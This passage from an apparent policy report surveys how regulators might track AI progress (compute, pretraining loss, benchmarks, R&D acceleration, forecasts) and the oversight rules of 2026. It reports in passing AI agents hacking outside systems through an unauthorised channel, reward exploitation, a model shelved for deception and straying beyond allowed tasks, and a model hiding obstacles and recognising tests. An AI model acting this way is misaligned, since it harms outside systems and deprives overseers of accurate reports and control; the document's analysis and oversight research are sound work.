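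The laws can still cover such a developer. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the compute threshold, and the strictest duties apply if it also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Kaplan's "most" suggests that at least one Claude model crossed the threshold, in which case Anthropic is covered. But the duty to publish a report before releasing a model applies only to models above the threshold, so the law may not require one for a more efficient model that is just as capable. The law counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as from the original run, so a developer can't keep a model below the threshold just by shifting compute to later training. California's technology department must also recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, though only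 the legislature can make them.

Europe's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new law. These powers make the European threshold more durable, provided that officials notice which smaller models deserve attention, which requires a measurement other than training compute.

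### Pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own record with the proposal, although the record helps competitors see where OpenAI stands.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how a language model's loss is calculated. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the values are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is about 0.80. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the two measures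 carry the same information.

OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), by two members of METR's staff, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

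A change like this would leave a regulator with much less time than it had planned for. Suppose that in 2025 a regulator had judged that models would become dangerous once their loss fell another 0.1. It would have had about four and a half years to prepare at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

The cause of the acceleration is unclear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up. By this account, the company had failed for two years to train larger base models, then fixed the problem, used all the research it had stored up, and scaled up quickly on spare hardware. Once it had caught up, the loss might go back to falling slowly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how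 OpenAI measured it. The sample of code was small, and partway through the record OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. The blogger doubts that this explains the drop.

Even with a reliable curve, a regulator would not know which abilities are coming. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" as models approach a loss of about 0.7, but does not know what they will be and concedes that "we may not be testing for them today". The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator could still use the measure to detect unusually fast improvement in base models, which would be a reason to look harder for new abilities.

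### Loss as a legal limit

Pachocki also wants developers to agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes the data but has three objections to using it as a limit.

First, he says that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Faisal gives the figures.

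| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Reinforcement learning made o3 more capable, and it barely changes the loss. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet similarly scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. A model with a low loss is therefore probably at least fairly capable, but one with a high loss may be capable too.

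Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat easily, because some changes to training raise a model's loss without making the model less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model trained never to use the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text, which would make its loss infinite, since −ln 0 is infinite. It would therefore meet any minimum set for loss, yet could still write excellent software. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one, and some changes that raise the loss have honest purposes.

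Comparisons between companies are difficult even when nobody cheats. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.65, and the second seems to have passed a limit that the first is far from reaching. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using the same text for every company. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test set.

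The third objection is that a company barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI found something similar after the Hugging Face break-in. A limit on loss could therefore push research towards the stage of training where the July failure probably began.

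Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit as part of a larger set of rules. They accept that further training alone may be enough to turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and that these methods could leak or produce a sudden jump when the limit ended. But they expect the benefits of the delay to outweigh these risks, and they think improving a flawed standard would be easier than starting from none.

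Alongside loss, Kaplan would track what the finished model can do, how well it can evade its monitoring systems, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Regulators would then depend on tests of finished models, and those tests have problems of their own.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test can distinguish between models only while some of them answer some of the questions correctly. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on one well-known exam, MMLU. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and by 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the result.

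Epoch AI's index gets around this by linking tests together. Its statistical method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, using models that took several of the same tests. This puts weak models that took easy tests on the same scale as strong models that took hard ones. The method still needs a test on which the newest models don't get nearly everything right.

METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Then Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress, while the upper end would mean a thirteenfold gain in less than three months. METR had too few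 long tasks to narrow the range, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would need.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An official could mistake the first increase for a breakthrough.

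*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, but did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks that depend on judgement may be a better guide to whether AI can run its own research, but they need human judges, who are slow and sometimes disagree.

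These problems matter most when a company wants to show that a model is safe. Companies often justify a release by pointing to a test that the model fails, which shows an upper limit on what it can do. Such tests are running out, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). Once a model passes every test, evaluators know only that its ability lies above the level of the hardest one.

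High scores can also exaggerate what models do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal records from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one observed at Google. Real tasks are messier and often less clearly specified. But OpenAI's records also show fast improvement. Its November post *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, so records of this kind keep including hard tasks, but a steady success rate could hide a large gain in ability.

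### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI is accelerating AI research, a regulator that plans from past trends will be late, whatever it measures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening at Anthropic. During the 11-week review, evaluators interviewed roughly 15 employees and saw results for models that the company had not released.

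METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The acceleration was 1.9-fold on Anthropic's capability index, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

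METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If progress is now exactly twice as fast as before, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast without that help. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but it had no decisive evidence for AI's share. Anthropic's staff disagreed about that share. AI systems had not yet carried out any major model-training project by themselves.

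*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, offers another explanation for why Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic merely adopted a method that OpenAI had used earlier. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports part of this, since the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, long before AI agents could have done much of the research. The lower estimate of 1.4 for the whole industry is also consistent with this explanation.

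This theory does not explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall faster in early 2026, since reinforcement learning hardly affects that loss. Someone who doubts that AI is speeding up research therefore has to assume that Anthropic started late and that OpenAI separately recovered. Both could have happened, but help from AI would explain both changes, which counts somewhat in its favour.

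The next year should help to show whether the speed-up was a one-off or will repeat. If progress continues at twice the old pace, two years will bring as much progress as four years used to. If AI keeps improving the research process and the pace doubles again in the second year, two years will bring as much as six used to.

The speed-up may also have occurred mainly where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, a set of unusual programming problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on problems like these.

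Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers. Its public statements have also been less informative than its private analysis. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company considered a factor above two plausible in the private version of that report, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

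Staff surveys are a poor substitute. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that its survey had too few participants and badly framed questions, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model in question was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mostly because of other evidence. It asked Anthropic for measures that would change earlier. Anthropic has since published some in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. The company plans to let embedded evaluators verify such figures. Regulators could use them to see that one company is about to speed up, but not to detect that a rival has found a better method.

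### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a player has to work out the goal without instructions. People could solve every environment, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard test setup. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but the fair comparison with March is on the standard setup, where the top score rose from under 1% to 79%. Zvi Mowshowitz collected these results in two November posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

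An official watching only this test would have had almost no warning in March, because a score near zero does not show how close a model is to succeeding. Steady progress could have produced the jump without a sudden discovery, because on many tests the score follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. If ability grew at a constant rate, the score could go from 0.7% to 3% after two months, 14% after four, 43% after six and 79% after eight. A regulator that tested models every two months would have seen the rise early, while one that tested twice a year would have seen the score go from near zero to near one half between tests.

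Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a task requires ten correct digits in a row, with no partial credit. A model that gets each digit right half the time solves about 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per digit it solves 11%, at 95% it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Smooth improvement in accuracy per digit therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply.

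Later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues trained small models further on a task they could not yet do and measured how this shifted the point at which the ability appeared. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

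The dispute matters less to a regulator than it may seem. A hack that requires ten steps fails if only nine succeed, so the danger can appear suddenly even when the underlying skill grows smoothly. If it does grow smoothly, evaluators can measure each step and raise the alarm before the whole attack works. They have to know the steps in advance, which they might for hacking but probably would not for an ability nobody has imagined. A fourfold increase in compute also gives little warning when algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, because better methods alone would provide the equivalent in about nine months.

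*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no known scale of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so the same progress may look gradual on one chart and explosive on another. This is a problem for any law that refers to a "large" jump in capability. Legislators would do better to name a specific ability, such as breaking into a defended network unaided.

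### Forecasting records

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on existential risk. Its participants included specialists in AI and other fields, as well as superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The AI specialists gave an 8.6% chance. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

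One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, but participants also underestimated progress on other AI tests. In a later review, the institute found little relationship between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, so a government cannot simply adopt the most accurate forecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction.

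People who study AI progress full-time have made the same mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews a forecast Cotra made in January 2026 for METR's time horizon. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The estimate for Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks. By early March, less than two months after the forecast, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

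Forecasts can also be too high. Naam finds that *AI 2027* implied task lengths more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. Forecasters have tended to expect models to pass a particular test later than they did, while some have overestimated how much useful work a model that passes can do. Regulators should treat test results and useful work as separate questions, because a model can be dangerous at hacking long before it can replace a research department.

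In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, among those who assumed it would happen this century. That standard is very demanding, and AI could become dangerous without meeting it. A median also doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks a much earlier date is. Someone whose median is 2050 may still see a 10% chance of the event by 2030, and a regulator planning for existential risk should care a good deal about that chance.

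These forecasts can help a legislature decide whether to create an emergency power now or wait. But none of the records suggests that anyone could predict the month of a breakthrough, or even reliably predict the year.

### Which discoveries the measures would reveal

The measures have different blind spots, so a regulator learns more from several of them together.

| Measure | Can warn of | Would miss |
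|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A very large run, before it starts | A better method that needs less compute |
| Pretraining loss | Base models improving faster than usual | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | A known danger, while models still partly fail | Abilities that nobody tests for |
| Records of AI-led research | Faster progress inside one company | Discoveries elsewhere |
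| Expert forecasts | A wide range of possible dates | The timing of a particular discovery |

If a company found a way to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual compute, the compute figure would fall, which might look reassuring, but the loss and test results would show that the model was as strong as ever. Gains from reinforcement learning would appear in the test results but not in the loss. An unexplained difference between two measures is therefore a good reason to send in evaluators.

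Nearly all of these measures would fail to detect the low-compute, brain-like method that Byrnes expects. Even pretraining loss might not apply, because the method would not necessarily predict text. A capability test would detect it only after someone had built a working system and let evaluators examine it.

### The lead of closed models over open ones

After a company's model shows a dangerous ability, regulators need to know how soon others will have it. One guide is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Analysts measure this lag by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score.

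Raschka's three-month estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* is for the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months for cyberattack abilities in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But it published that figure in October, before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, so the two estimates do not describe the same models.

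The difference could determine whether an emergency order comes in time. Regulators should therefore measure the gap separately for each danger, because an overall score may be a poor guide to the dangers from hacking or biology.

Both estimates start from the day the closed model became public. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, an embedded evaluator has two months more lead than an office that examines only released models. Theft of the weights would remove the lead, and distillation might shorten it.

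The gap also depends on which government is acting. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier. A US order could stop Amazon from publishing the weights of its next model, but it would not bind Moonshot, whose model was about three months behind.

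## Rules in force: what current oversight has changed inside AI companies

Few of the rules that apply to frontier developers in December 2026 limit research. Most require companies to document how they manage risk and to tell officials when something goes wrong. Companies now publish more and give a few outsiders access, but in the two clearest cases of a model not reaching customers, the cause was an old export law in one and the company's own tests in the other.

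### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the strictest general law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. The Act identifies these models mainly by a compute threshold. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, so officials can learn about a model before its training ends.

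A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. It asks a company to give the AI Office, part of the Commission, a safety framework and then a report on each model before putting that model on the European market. In most cases the company should also bring in outside evaluators. The office does not have to approve the report, so this is closer to disclosure than to a licence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has not signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

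For the first year, officials could not punish anyone under these rules. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. Outsiders also cannot read the full reports that companies submit, so they cannot tell whether a company has changed a model because of them.

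The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so the exemption probably covered it.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It doesn't require any official to examine the model. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.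 Violations include a company's failure to follow its own framework.

SB 53 covers models that only a company's staff use. The framework must address internal use, including the danger that a model evades the people and systems overseeing it. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that danger, normally every three months.

The duty to report incidents is narrower. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would not have counted on that basis. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in under that category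 because its agents used an unauthorised channel, but its lawyers could have argued that the category did not apply.

The law's protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger may matter more than its fines. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

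New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it can explain little of what companies did in 2026.

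Both states mostly made existing company practices mandatory. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and now lists beside it a Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote for California's SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other frontier companies already did. If so, the main effect is to make those practices harder to drop. A company under commercial pressure could once abandon a safety policy quietly, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must now publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

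### The June order and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing framework. Companies can give the government access to their top models for up to 30 days before release. The order focuses on hacking, and the National Security Agency is to develop classified tests for it. Companies that decline face no penalty under the order, which also disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

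On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. Export controls do not depend on a company's consent. They are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and US rules can count giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export. A company cannot easily check the nationality of everyone who uses its app, which may be why Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers. The models returned on 1 July.

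The department could move quickly because Congress had already given it the power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such controls from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and collect comments, and from much of the review by courts. The department could therefore enforce them almost immediately, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. But the lack of checks that lets officials act quickly also means they can misuse the power. They did not have to prove a danger in public first, and a company in Anthropic's position can do little except negotiate.

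An export control also restricts only who receives a technology, so it would not by itself stop Anthropic's American staff from using the same two models to build their successors. At most, the withdrawal prevented whatever harm customers would have done with the models in those 19 days, and nobody has shown how much that was.

It probably had a larger effect on how companies treated the voluntary framework. After June they knew the government could take a model off the market overnight, so they had a strong reason to cooperate when officials asked. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Outsiders cannot check how well it works. The technology news site The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

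### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

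The decision to delay the product came at an awkward time, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors that week. Basu reports that Sam Altman also said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

No law compelled OpenAI to hold the model back. If OpenAI's standards were part of its published framework, SB 53 may have given them some legal weight, but the company wrote those standards and could have written weaker ones. It was also under other pressure. The Hugging Face break-in was two months old, and the White House was about to announce its accord with the industry. Fear of stricter rules may have influenced OpenAI, or its managers may have thought the model was unsafe. One decision is not enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

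The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work. The system card, OpenAI's technical account of the release, added that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes its good scores harder to trust. OpenAI's restraint kept a worse model from the public and delayed the release by a month or so, but the model it released instead was not clearly safer than the one people already had.

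Shelving a release does not stop research either. Staff can keep using the model internally, and if the company shelved it because of an alignment failure, safety researchers may want to study that failure.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day after the Reuters report, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. They agreed to four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment both during training and after release. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to check it again. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from all of them.

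As written, the accord goes further into research than the state laws do, because it covers training and the danger that a model hacks systems in unintended ways. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

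The accord originally had no deadlines, but the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

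Each company writes its own minimum standards and chooses its own auditor. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer.

| Rule | Duty before release | Who checks | Penalty | Known change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests, risk reduction, report to regulator | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal | Most leading Western developers signed a common code |
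| SB 53 (California) | Public framework and model report | Attorney general, afterwards | Up to $1 million per violation | Safety policies became legal commitments |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Public safety framework | New state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Duties not yet due |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Federal agencies | None in the order | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's first release |
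| September 2026 accord | Internal controls, outside evaluator | Evaluator the company chooses | None | OpenAI began a pilot with four evaluators |

### How embedded evaluators work

The accord's outside auditor could be an accountant who visits once a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and let evaluators work inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, explains why in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months, and the model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Testing a finished model also cannot establish whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it, or how managers respond to an alarm. Apollo argues that tests of finished models could not have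 caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the public should be able to hold it accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators read it and publish their conclusions. The company says evaluators should hold no shares in it. METR can publish without Anthropic's consent, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

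These terms are new. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later METR published its study of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which drew on much more access but was heavily redacted. Evaluators with wider access see more that a company will want to hide, so that access does not necessarily tell the public more. However, METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

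OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope in a secure area on OpenAI's premises, under rules that include disclosure of conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period. The groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

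Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for models that try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly what it could not see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week examination of one part of the process, OpenAI's own alignment tests after the main training.

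On 12 September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but credits OpenAI for choosing good evaluators when it wasn't required to have any. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as a way of meeting the accord and leaves out Altman's stronger promise. One risk of a weak voluntary standard is that a company that has promised more can fall back on it.

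Even the narrower access would have been useful in the spring. Apollo's questions about training rewards and internal use concern problems close to those that occurred before the Hugging Face break-in, when some agents had earned rewards for exploiting their surroundings. A team that arrived for six weeks in the autumn would have missed those problems.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

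Anthropic's 186-page risk report of August 2026 allows a fairly direct test of what outside access adds, because METR could compare the public version with a private one. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights the disclosure of a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in important settings from "very low" to "low".

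Anthropic was less forthcoming about the speed of its research. It put the speed-up below a factor of two in the public version, but acknowledged in the private one that the figure might be higher. Brinsa adds that the private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low. METR, whose own calculation gave 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

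The public statement, though not false, hid how close the company was to one of its own limits. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which readers of the public version had little reason to suspect.

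Even specialists had underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Access also helped correct exaggeration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run.

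METR published its review on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have prompted the decision, or Anthropic may have been about to reach it anyway, since it had the evidence all along.

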